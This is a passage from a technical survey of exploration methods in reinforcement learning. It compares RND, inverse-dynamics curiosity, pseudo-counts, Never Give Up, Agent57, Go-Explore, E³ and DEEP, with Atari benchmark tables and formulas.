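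The experiment tested two bonuses, both based on errors in predicting features of the next image rather than the raw image. For the first, the features are the output of a fixed random network. The second, called inverse-dynamics curiosity, takes its features from a network trained to identify which action the agent took between two successive images. That training doesn't encourage the network to represent things the agent can't influence, so the second bonus should ignore a television that flickers by itself. It fails when the agent holds the remote control, because a change of channel then reveals which action the agent took.

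RND was not in this experiment. Its predictor works on the image the agent is already looking at, so chance doesn't affect the correct answer. If a television shows 30 fixed pictures in random order, a model that guesses the next picture will always be wrong 29 times out of 30. RND's predictor trains on the same 30 pictures repeatedly and learns the answer for each, so the bonus disappears. But every image of static is new, so RND's bonus for static fades only as far as the predictor generalizes from old static to new.

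Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much noise reduces RND's exploration. They used a task in which a car moves in a valley, and divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 cells. In the noisy version, one extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. RND agents visited 45.5% of the cells without noise and 28.0% with it, a relative drop of 38.5%. Agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, a relative drop of 85.9%. Noise therefore reduced RND's coverage by a smaller proportion, but RND visited only half as many cells without noise, and its averages are rough because each method had only five runs.

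The most robust method in the test was the researchers' own, which fell from 76.5% to 67.0%. It rewards the agent for improving its predictions, so the agent gets no reward for watching static, which it can't learn to predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the first to propose a solution to the problem. Burda and colleagues knew of such methods but thought they required too much computation to use at scale. By 2025 computation was less of an obstacle, and Hou and colleagues report that their agent made real progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million.

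### Sixty games instead of one

Exploration bonuses may work better in games than elsewhere, because game designers tend to put points where there is something new to see. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without any task reward. Agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity still outscored random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of bricks becomes less familiar as the agent knocks out more of them, and losing brings back the full wall it has already seen many times. But in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

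Early results suggested that adding a bonus to the task reward could hurt as well as help. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that a prediction-error bonus sped up learning in several Atari games but lowered the score in Q\*bert. That game's appearance changes dramatically during play, and the predictor couldn't adapt quickly enough, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus.

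The broadest test came from Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. Earlier papers had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made it hard to tell what the bonus itself contributed. Taïga and colleagues gave every agent the same algorithm, Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning, and trained it for 200 million frames on each of 60 games. They tested four bonuses:

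- pseudo-counts based on a simple density model called CTS
- pseudo-counts based on PixelCNN, a neural network
- ICM, which is inverse-dynamics curiosity
- RND

They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, in which the share of random actions fell to 1% early in training, and with NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. The table gives average scores at 200 million frames for ten of the games. The first four are among the seven that researchers had classed as hardest to explore.

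| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
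| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 12,396 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
| Up 'n Down | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 21,800 | 24,751 | 43,346 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 2,171 | 32 | 2,264 |
| Tennis | 0 | −1 | 23 | 23 | 3 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus beat ε-greedy exploration, and RND was hardly better than the older CTS pseudo-counts. In the other six hard games, Taïga and colleagues found that no bonus clearly helped, and in Gravitar ε-greedy did much better than the bonuses. Those six games were considered hard because a weaker learning algorithm had failed at them, but Rainbow could score in several of them without a bonus.

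RND showed no general benefit across the 60 games. It finished above ε-greedy in 25, below it in 34 and level with it in one. Many of the differences are tiny, and chance could easily produce such a split. But some differences are very large, and these depend on the bonus. RND lowered the agent's score by almost four fifths in Chopper Command, where the other bonuses did little damage. In Tennis, both kinds of pseudo-count took the agent from a draw to a near-perfect win. Taïga and colleagues had hoped that bonuses would trade some performance in easy games for gains in hard ones, but the gains and losses didn't follow the difficulty of exploration.

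### Bias, tuning or training time

We would expect scores like these if bonuses pull the policy away from the task. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the benchmark, offers this interpretation and describes bonuses as "skewing the reward landscape". It also notes that NoisyNets, the most consistent method, optimizes the true reward. But NoisyNets also explores differently, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

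Tuning is one possible alternative explanation. Taïga and colleagues first chose the bonus weights by their results in Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard practice. Agents that explore a lot do better in a game with so little reward, so the same weights may be too high elsewhere. They therefore retuned CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. The new weights helped in those games. In Seaquest, for example, the advantage of CTS over ε-greedy grew from 120% to 140%. In easy games outside that group, neither bonus did better than before.

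Even smaller weights might have worked better, because the best weight for each bonus was the smallest that Taïga and colleagues tried in the second round of tuning. The best weight for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while RND's stayed at 0.00005. At a weight of zero, both agents would have been ordinary ε-greedy agents, so with enough tuning a bonus should never do much worse than ε-greedy on the games used to tune it. Taïga and colleagues did not find a single weight that kept the gains in Montezuma's Revenge without the losses elsewhere, and it is still unclear whether one exists.

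The benchmark also used a reduced version of RND. The 2019 paper acknowledges that this version used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical. For example, Rainbow used a discount factor of 0.99, whereas the original RND agent had gained a great deal from 0.999. These differences may partly explain why RND scored 5,199 in the benchmark and 8,152 in the original paper, although the algorithms and the length of training also differed.

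Taïga and colleagues extended some of the runs to one billion frames. All methods kept improving in the easier games, but scores in the hard ones mostly leveled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge gained from the extra training. The researchers suspect that the bonuses had shrunk so much that the agents had little reason to explore, but they had not tuned the agents for such long runs.

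Two papers from 2026 describe ways this could happen. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* shows mathematically that RND's predictor can come to match the target even in places the agent has never visited, so that new states earn no bonus. Burda and colleagues had looked for this failure in their test with handwritten digits and had not found it. The 2026 paper proposes a different kind of random target, which designers can adjust to vary more sharply between states.

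Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found a problem in how the policy itself learns. Their agent explored a U-shaped maze without any task reward, using a bonus based on its uncertainty. Because the bonus kept moving to new places, the agent had to keep relearning where to go. More and more units in its networks became inactive, and exploration stalled. Regularly blending the exploration networks with fresh random weights prevented this. Neither this problem nor a vanishing bonus is a form of bias. An agent whose bonus has vanished pursues only the task, and it does badly because it stopped exploring too soon.

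The most suggestive case of bias in the benchmark is Enduro, a racing game. The ICM agent averaged 1,727 points after 10 million frames and 1,683 after 50 million, but only 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. The ε-greedy agent stayed above 2,100 from 50 million frames on. The bonus may have drawn the ICM agent away from a good policy, or its Q-network may have become unstable. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations. To find out, the researchers would have had to train a second network on the same experience with only the task reward. If that network had still played well, it would have shown that the bonus caused the decline.

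*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) reports an experiment close to this test. In its version of RND, one network learns the value of each action from task reward and another learns the value of future bonuses. The agent adds the two values only when it chooses an action, so the first network never trains on the bonus. On Breakout, Pong and Q\*bert, RND performed about as well as the paper's own method. On Gravitar, RND was ahead early in training but lost its lead.

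These results are also inconclusive, because Wahab and colleagues ran each agent three times per game and report no ε-greedy agent for comparison on Atari. Their scores also come from the agent acting with the bonus included, so they don't show how well it would have played using the task values alone. In the same paper, RND failed to learn the best policy in most runs of DeepSea, a grid that bonuses based on visit counts solve reliably. Wahab and colleagues attribute this failure to a limit of bonuses like RND's, which can only draw an agent back to states it has already reached.

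## Atari agents that kept a policy free of the bonus: Never Give Up, Agent57 and Go-Explore

Around 2020, three Atari agents separated the search for points from the search for novelty. Never Give Up trains one network to play with many bonus weights, including zero. Agent57 splits that network in two and chooses among the bonus weights according to the scores they earn. Go-Explore gives no novelty bonus and uses novelty only to decide where to search next. All three did well in games where earlier agents had barely scored. But in most games, Never Give Up's bonus-free policy scored lower than a similar agent trained without a bonus.

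### A bonus that returns every episode

An ordinary novelty bonus fades permanently, so it stops drawing the agent back to a familiar room, even if a door on the far side leads somewhere new. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) multiplies two measures of novelty to produce a bonus that partly resets at the start of each episode.

One measure covers the current episode. A network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, and the agent stores these lists in a memory that starts each episode empty. The bonus is high when a screen's list is far from its ten nearest neighbors in the memory. If screens were either identical or completely different, the bonus would be roughly 1/√n for a screen seen n times in that episode. The network is trained the same way as in inverse-dynamics curiosity, so training does little to make it represent things the agent can't influence.

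The other measure covers the agent's whole lifetime and uses RND. Let α be 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its running average. Then

r_bonus = r_episode · min(max(α, 1), 5)

A screen two standard deviations above the average has α = 3, so the agent gets three times the episode bonus for reaching it. The multiplier never falls below 1, so the agent still gets the full episode bonus the first time a screen appears in a new episode, even if it has seen that screen in thousands of earlier episodes.

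Badia and colleagues tested this bonus without any task reward in random mazes of 21 by 21 cells, where the walls changed color at every step. Their agent learned to search each maze branch by branch and to backtrack out of dead ends. An RND agent learned to avoid the walls, since touching one ended the episode, but it didn't learn to explore because the changing colors gave it new screens even when it moved back and forth between two cells.

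A bonus that never runs out keeps distorting the task, as it did in DoorKey, where agents dawdled. The researchers therefore also trained a policy without the bonus.

### Thirty-two policies in one network

Never Give Up, or NGU, learns 32 policies at once. Each maximizes r_task + λ · r_bonus with its own bonus weight λ, which the papers write as β. The weights run from 0 to 0.3, and the policy with λ = 0 is the task policy. All 32 use the same network, which receives a code for the current λ along with the screen. As in the RND agent, the task gets the higher discount factor, which falls from 0.997 for the task policy to 0.99 for the most exploratory one.

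NGU's learning algorithm comes from R2D2, an off-policy agent whose network has a memory of recent steps. NGU runs 256 copies of the game in parallel, each with a fixed λ, and stores their experience in one replay buffer.

By default, each recorded sequence trains only the policy whose λ produced it, so the policies help each other only through the network's shared weights. Such a buffer would also let the task policy learn from what the exploratory policies found, but the default setup doesn't use it that way. If exploratory play teaches the network to climb ladders and jump over skulls, the task policy can use those skills too, but it has to reach the points itself.

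Badia and colleagues also tried filling half of each training batch with experience from other values of λ. The average score over three runs rose from 10,400 to 12,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, but fell from 8,400 to 5,100 in Pitfall! and from 100,000 to 58,800 in Private Eye. In Private Eye, almost all the points above 40,000 come from two rewards of about 30,000 each, so the gap there is little more than one of these rewards. The results are weak evidence that sharing experience hurts, but they show that NGU's success didn't depend on sharing.

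The next table shows how the number of policies affected the scores. The agent with one policy has λ = 0.3, so it maximizes the usual mix of reward and bonus. The others use λ = 0 when tested.

| Policies | Pong | Breakout | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.4 | 864 | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 576 | 11,100 | −2 | 40,600 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 524 | 7,800 | −2 | 38,500 |
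| 16 | 17.2 | 549 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 52,000 |
| 32 | 19.6 | 533 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

In Pong, the agent trained only on the mixed objective lost heavily, but adding one policy with λ = 0 was enough to win almost every point. In Breakout, where the bonus suits the game, the agent with only the mixed-objective policy got the best score in the table.

In Pitfall!, the task policy learned to score only when it was trained with many other policies. It never did so in a set of two or eight, although a single bonus-seeking policy did. Badia and colleagues argue that a family of policies that changes gradually is easier to train than two very different ones. This fits with the fact that the policies do not share experience. A task policy that has never scored can learn the other policies' behavior only through the shared weights, and the behavior of a policy with a slightly larger λ is easier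 to learn than that of one with a λ of 0.3.

### How the task policy compared with the exploratory one

The Atari benchmark of Taïga and colleagues couldn't show whether a bonus had led its agents away from good play. NGU allows a more direct comparison, because the same trained network can play with λ = 0 or λ = 0.3. The table compares both with R2D2 using the same learning rule and no bonus. Some averages differ slightly from those above because they come from a different set of results.

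| Game | R2D2, no bonus | NGU, λ = 0 | NGU, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 100.0 | 99.7 | 3.8 |
| Enduro | 2,400 | 2,000 | 683 |
| Beam Rider | 103,900 | 63,600 | 31,900 |
| Private Eye | 31,500 | 100,000 | 65,600 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 |
| Robotank | 142 | 9 | 25 |
| Surround | 9.8 | −9.6 | −7.3 |

Across all 57 games, the task policy scored higher than the exploratory one in 45, lower in 11 and the same in one. In Boxing, the exploratory policy hardly scored, while the task policy from the same network won almost every bout by the maximum margin. This is good evidence that a persistent bonus can make a network play worse than it is able to. The test is imperfect because the two policies also had different discount factors and learned from different experience.

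Montezuma's Revenge is the most interesting exception. To score more than about 16,000, the agent must reach the second level, which takes a long series of steps that earn no immediate points and sometimes can't be undone. The exploratory policy took those steps because it was rewarded for novelty. The task policy had to learn their value only from points scored much later, and it often failed to.

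NGU's task policy scored lower than R2D2 in 37 of the 57 games and higher in 18. Many of the differences are small, but in Surround, Ice Hockey and Robotank, R2D2 played very well and NGU's task policy failed. The task policy's objective contained no bonus, so a biased objective can't explain this. Badia and colleagues suspected that the features the network learned for the bonus were interfering with the task, and suggested that the policies should share less.

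### Agent57: two networks and a choice of policies

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, followed that suggestion. They split the value function into two networks of the same design, one for future task reward and one for future bonus:

Q = Q_task + λ · Q_bonus

The split does not change what a policy with a given λ tries to maximize. Let a* be the action with the highest total Q in the next state s′. The two networks learn towards

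r_task + γQ_task(s′, a*)  and  r_bonus + γQ_bonus(s′, a*)

Multiplying the second target by λ and adding it to the first gives

r_task + λ · r_bonus + γ max Q(s′, ·)

which is the ordinary Q-learning target for the mixed objective. In the paper, Badia and colleagues prove that the split and unsplit versions converge to the same values. If λ is greater than 0, Q_task therefore estimates how many points the agent will get while it also chases novelty. It measures the best possible play for points only when λ = 0.

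The benefit is that each network handles only one kind of number. The "random coin" test shows why this matters. The agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 cells. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. The agent does best at the task by going straight to the coin, but earns the most bonus by avoiding it and visiting every other cell.

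If each new cell gave a bonus of 1 and γ were 0.99, a walk of 200 new cells would be worth about 87 in bonuses, or 26 after multiplying by λ = 0.3. A single network would have to output values near 26 for the exploratory policy and no more than 1 for the task policy, in the same room. NGU's task policy had more trouble finding the coin as the researchers raised the largest bonus weight. With separate networks, it worked across a much wider range of weights. The researchers note that the problem would disappear if the episode continued after the coin, because both policies could then start by collecting it.

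Agent57 also changes how often each policy plays. NGU gives all 32 a similar share of the experience. Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm to choose one policy, with its own λ and discount factor, at the start of every episode. Half the time the choice is random. Otherwise the agent takes the policy with the best average task score over its last 160 episodes, plus a small allowance for policies it has tried less often. The task score excludes the exploration bonus. A third change is training the network on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80.

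The same kind of procedure picks the policy for testing, so Agent57 keeps a bonus-free policy (λ = 0) available but may end up using another. In the game Hero, a policy with a high bonus weight and a low discount factor was usually the best throughout training. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, the choice moved from exploratory policies towards task-focused ones. This selection rejects bonuses that lower the score, but it can't reject odd behavior that leaves the score unchanged, such as the RND agent's habit of playing with deadly objects.

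### What the split contributed to the record

Agent57 was the first agent to score above the standard human benchmark in all 57 games. Never Give Up had beaten the benchmark in 51 games and R2D2 in 52. Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed it, after 78 billion frames.

Most of this result did not depend on the bonus. Badia and colleagues also gave R2D2 the procedure for choosing policies but no exploration bonus, so it chose only among discount factors. This version beat the human benchmark in 54 games and fell short in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, which are famous for being hard to explore. The bonus got Agent57 past the benchmark in those three games. But the median score was higher without the bonus, at 2,358% compared with 1,933% for Agent57, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%.

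The researchers tested the split on its own on ten difficult games, seven of which are in the table. NGU's scores differ from the earlier ones because they come from new runs.

| Game | NGU | NGU with split networks | NGU with policy choice | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround | −9.3 | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.5 |
| Skiing | −24,271 | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 7,254 | 44,771 | 43,964 | 44,200 |
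| Venture | 1,747 | 3,249 | 2,228 | 2,624 |
| Pitfall! | 15,334 | 15,195 | 2,980 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 100,314 | 63,953 | 43,823 | 79,716 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,094 | 11,540 | 7,620 | 9,352 |

Surround is the clearest case for the split. Two players leave trails behind them, and each tries to box the other in. Winning a point sends both back to the start, much as the coin ends the episode, so an agent seeking novelty may prefer to keep wandering. The split alone took NGU from losing almost every point to nearly perfect play, while the choice of policies alone barely helped. In Skiing it was the other way around. The penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, so the agent needed a very high discount factor to learn from it.

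Average scores in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge fell with the split, although the paper describes it as an improvement that made none of the ten games worse. The runs varied so much that chance could account for the drops. Removing the split from Agent57 lowered overall performance across the ten games by more than 20%, with scores above human level counted as equal to it. Agent57 also recovered in Ice Hockey and Robotank, but those games were not among the ten, so it is unknown how much the split contributed.

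These results change the explanation for NGU's failures. In Surround, the task policy was trained only on the game's reward but still lost, because it shared a network with policies that were also trained on the exploration bonus. Removing the bonus from a policy's reward isn't enough if the bonus can still disturb how that policy learns.

### Detachment and derailment

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) attribute most failures of exploration to a different weakness. They argue that agents forget how to return to promising places (detachment) or fail on the way there (derailment).

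Detachment means that an algorithm loses track of areas worth exploring from and stops visiting them before exploring them thoroughly. Suppose a corridor leads in two directions. The agent goes some way to the left, uses up the bonus there, then happens to turn right and spends a long time on that side. Meanwhile, its network forgets the route to the unexplored area on the left. The bonus that first led the agent along that route is gone, so nothing guides it back.

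Derailment means that the agent's own exploratory actions stop it from returning to a state it has reached before. If a ledge takes 500 exact moves to reach, an agent that acts at random 1% of the time will make all 500 without a random action in only 0.7% of its attempts. If it acts at random 0.1% of the time, it succeeds in about 61% of its attempts, but then it hardly explores once it gets there.

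Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that a bonus that grows back would cure detachment, since the agent could use it up and forget the route again. NGU's episode bonus grows back in this way, and one experiment in the NGU paper suggests that such a bonus can at least reduce the problem. Badia and colleagues gave a single-policy agent the main facts about Montezuma's Revenge, such as its position and number of keys, and cleared its memory only after every third episode, so doors opened in the first episode were no longer novel in the second. The agent learned to use its keys differently in each episode, and its score rose from about 14,700 in the first episode after a reset to about 34,000 in the third. With learned features instead of these facts, it did not vary its use of the keys.

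### Go-Explore's archive

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method of the same name that deals with both problems by keeping records outside the network. The first of its two phases needs no neural network.

The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached. To group similar screens, it shrinks each one to a coarse gray image and treats all screens with the same image as one cell. For each cell, the archive holds a saved copy of the game at that point and the sequence of actions that led there. The search then repeats four steps:

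1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for those the search has seen less often.
2. Return to it by loading the saved game.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that movement has some direction.
4. Add any new cells, and replace the record for an old cell if the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

Step 1 gives each cell a weight of 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier searches that visited it. A cell with a count of 99 is a tenth as likely to be chosen as one with a count of zero. This is almost the same formula as the count-based bonus, but here it only affects where a search starts, so no policy learns to value novelty. Loading the game also prevents derailment, because the program doesn't have to play its way back to the cell.

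This search produces a list of button presses, which would fail if anything in the game changed. The second phase, called robustification, turns the list into a policy that can handle randomness. During this phase, as in the RND tests, the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The agent starts near the end of a recorded route and practices with PPO until it scores at least as well as the recording did from there. Its starting point then moves back a little, and this repeats towards the beginning of the game. The agent also trains to imitate recorded actions when they led to more reward than it expected. Its only reward is the rescaled game score.

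The search ran for 2 billion frames, and the second phase usually ran for 10 billion. This table compares the final policies with Agent57 in seven of the eleven games that Ecoffet and colleagues ran both phases on.

| Game | Go-Explore | Agent57 | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 9,352 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 6,954 | 18,756 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 79,717 | 69,571 |
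| Gravitar | 7,588 | 19,214 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 44,200 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 2,628 | 1,187 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −4,203 | −4,336 |

Go-Explore scored higher than Agent57 in seven of the eleven games, even though Agent57 played an easier version without the repeated actions. But unlike Go-Explore, Agent57 had no saved games to load.

Go-Explore performed far better when it used information about the game. Its cells then recorded the agent's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and keys. The final policies averaged 1,731,645 points in Montezuma's Revenge, more than the human record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall! they averaged 102,571 of a possible 112,000.

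A robotics test compared the archive directly with a bonus. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it was rewarded only if it succeeded. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames, and its second phase produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. A PPO agent with a count-based bonus over the same cells never placed the object in 2 billion frames of training.

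In 18 of 20 bonus runs that Ecoffet and colleagues examined, the agent touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it, although grasping earned a larger bonus. They interpreted this as derailment, though an agent that was slow to learn a difficult movement could show the same pattern. Either way, a separate task policy would not have helped in these runs, because their data contained no task reward to learn from.

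### Returning without a saved game

A program can save and reload the state of a simulator, but not of the real world. Even in a simulator, reloading can lead the search to a bad solution. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe bridge some distance away. By saving its progress after each lucky step between the cars, the search would find a route straight across. It would keep this route because it is shorter than the one over the bridge, even though practice might never make it safe.

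A second version of Go-Explore therefore trains a policy to return. The policy receives a target cell as an input and follows the recorded route to it, cell by cell. It earns 1 for each intermediate target and 3 for the last, in addition to the game's own rewards, so it is again trained on a sum of two rewards. But the extra reward is for reaching the targets it is given, so the designers can control the policy by choosing its target. In testing, they set the target to the cell with the highest score.

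With the same kind of information about rooms and positions, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!. The Montezuma's Revenge score is far above that of any bonus-based agent, but Go-Explore with reloading scored about 18 times as much in that game and five times as much in Pitfall!. After reaching a cell, the agent found about four times as many new cells when it used the trained policy to aim for further targets as when it acted at random.

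### What each design separates

The three designs put the boundary between task and exploration in different places.

| | Never Give Up | Agent57 | Go-Explore, with reloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of novelty | Part of the reward | Part of the reward | Choice of starting point |
| Reward of the final policy | Task reward | Task reward plus the bonus at the best-scoring weight, possibly zero | Task reward |
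| What the final policy shares with exploration | The whole network | The task-value network, and the bonus network if its weight isn't zero | Recorded routes |

Only Go-Explore keeps the bonus out of its final policy entirely, and that policy still benefits from what exploration found. It also avoids much of the distribution shift that comes with learning from data collected by another policy, because the agent practices from points along the recorded routes and sees the results of its own actions. Go-Explore requires a second long phase of training and, in its strongest form, a simulator that can save and reload its state.

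The results from these agents don't isolate the effect of removing the bonus from the reward, because Go-Explore changed the whole method of exploration and the policies in NGU and Agent57 learned from their own experience. A cleaner test would be to train two separate policies on the same experience, one with the bonus and one without.

### Later uses

Later work on Agent57 focused on reducing the very large amount of data it needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor called MEME. In the game Asterix, MEME averaged about 862,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 averaged about 2,800 after a billion and 763,000 after 90 billion. But in Beam Rider, MEME averaged about 52,000 points after a billion frames, far below the 284,000 that Agent57 eventually reached.

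*Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) lists applications of Go-Explore to text adventures, the search for situations in which self-driving vehicles fail, and quality testing of games. In the last two, a recorded route to a failure can be useful even without a robust policy. *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines Go-Explore with an ordinary bonus. Its agents train on curiosity rewards, and at the end of each episode they replay a stored route and explore from there for a fixed number of steps. The extra experience goes into the replay buffer, and the paper reports better performance and faster training.

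## Two policies trained from one pool of experience: the DEEP experiments

Never Give Up and Agent57 included a policy without a bonus, but that policy shared a network with bonus-seeking policies and learned mostly from its own play. DEEP, short for Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies, gives the exploration policy and the task policy separate networks and trains both on everything the agent has done. Whitney and colleagues developed it in 2021 for simulated robots. They assumed that experience is scarce, so the task policy has to be good after a few hundred episodes.

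The idea of separating exploration from earning reward is much older. E³, from 1998, computes one plan for exploring and another for earning reward. A method from 2006 uses one value function to choose actions and another to learn the task.

### E³: two plans from one model

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes E³, or Explicit Explore or Exploit, an algorithm in which an agent builds a model of its environment and computes two plans from that model. E³ never adds a bonus to the task reward.

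In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits, it has good estimates of the state's reward and of where each action leads, and the state counts as known. The agent's model contains only the known states, plus one extra state that represents all the others. The agent makes two plans with this model. In the first, the known states have their estimated task rewards and the extra state has zero reward, so the agent looks for the best return it can get within the known states. In the second, only the extra state has a reward, so the agent looks for a quick route out of the known states.

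Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of these plans is always useful. Let G be the most the agent could earn in T steps, and suppose every plan that stays among the known states falls short of the best policy by more than α. The best policy must earn the missing reward on runs that leave the known states. No run earns more than G, so at least a fraction α/G of the best policy's runs must leave. If G is 100 and the designers accept a shortfall of 10, either the first plan is good enough or there is a plan with at least a 10% chance of reaching an unknown state. The agent can't explore forever, because each state becomes known after a limited number of visits.

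The agent uses the first plan if its return is close enough to the best possible, and otherwise explores. If the designers don't know the best possible return, the agent can explore whenever its chance of getting out is above the threshold. Under this rule, it explores everything within reach before trying to earn any reward.

The number of actions E³ needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the horizon. Earlier guarantees for general tasks held only as experience grew without limit. But the number of visits that makes a state known grows with (N·T·G/ε)⁴, where N is the number of states and ε the acceptable shortfall, and this factor is 10²⁴ when N, T and G are 100 and ε is 1. Kearns and Singh thought a practical version would need far less experience than their bounds suggest. They also hoped for a version that replaced the model with a policy, "or perhaps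 several", which is roughly what DEEP does. Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, kept the models and extended the approach to large or infinite state spaces. His agent maintains several models that fit its experience and explores where their predictions disagree.

### Paying the explorer for what the task policy learns

Şimşek and Barto (2006), in *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, asked how an agent should act if its only purpose is to learn a good policy for later use. Their agent has a task value function, which learns from the task reward, and a behavior value function, which chooses the actions during training. The behavior value function never receives the task reward. Its reward at step t is

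r_bonus = p + Σ (Vmax_t(s) − Vmax_t−1(s))

where the sum runs over all states, Vmax_t(s) is the highest value the task value function has given state s so far, and p is a small penalty for each action. The explorer therefore earns a reward when its latest action has raised the task value estimates.

In the five-cell corridor, the explorer would receive a reward of 1 when the agent first reached the goal, because the value of the neighboring cell would rise from 0 to 1. It would receive 0.9 and 0.81 as the other two cells got their values. After that, it would receive only the penalty. A novelty bonus would also reward the agent for visiting the worthless cell at the top.

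Ideally, the explorer's reward at each step would be the true improvement in the task policy's value. These improvements would add up to the final policy's value minus the initial policy's value, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. An explorer that maximized this total would produce the best task policy possible in the available time. The agent can't compute the true improvements, so it uses changes in its own estimates.

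Şimşek and Barto tested the method in a maze with four exits worth 1, 1, 2 and 5, where one move in ten went in a random direction. Over 30 runs, the task policy improved faster than when the agent explored by acting randomly, by choosing the least-tried action or by using the penalty alone. The explorer stayed wherever values were still rising, which spread the exits' rewards back through the maze. In a second test, the agent practiced reaching a doorway between two rooms and then used this skill in a longer task. It needed much less practice than the other agents to reach full performance.

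The method has little to guide it before the agent finds its first task reward. The penalty does lower the values of actions the agent has tried below those of untried actions, which start at zero. This is enough when the values are stored in a table, but a neural network generalizes from the tried actions to the untried ones, so the untried actions soon lose their advantage.

Other deep-learning methods separated exploration from exploitation before DEEP. *MULEX* (2019) optimizes different losses for the two in parallel. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) argues that designers should be able to collect experience purely for exploration or purely for exploitation, since the two can conflict.

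### How DEEP trains its two policies

DEEP stores all its experience in one replay buffer. In the robot tasks, the task policy is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. The task policy learns from the task rewards in the buffer and never receives the bonus.

The exploration policy learns only from the bonus, whereas the one that Schäfer and colleagues train also receives the task reward. The bonus depends on how much similar experience the agent already has. Let x be a state and action together, and x₁ to xₙ all the earlier pairs. Then

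N̂(x) = k(x₁, x) + k(x₂, x) + … + k(xₙ, x)

k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

r_bonus(x) = 1/√N̂(x)

The kernel k measures how similar two pairs are, and the diagonal matrix Σ sets how quickly similarity falls off in each dimension. An identical earlier pair adds 1 to the count. A pair one standard deviation away in one dimension adds 0.61, and a pair two standard deviations away adds 0.14. Together these three pairs give a count of about 1.74 and a bonus of 0.76. In the grid experiments, Whitney and colleagues used an ordinary count instead.

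DEEP recomputes the bonus at every update, so the exploration policy doesn't learn from outdated bonuses. It also updates the exploration values after every step, with a high learning rate, so an agent that has just entered a dead end can stop exploring it and move on within the same episode. Such aggressive updates might destabilize a policy that has to converge on a good solution, but the exploration policy doesn't have to converge.

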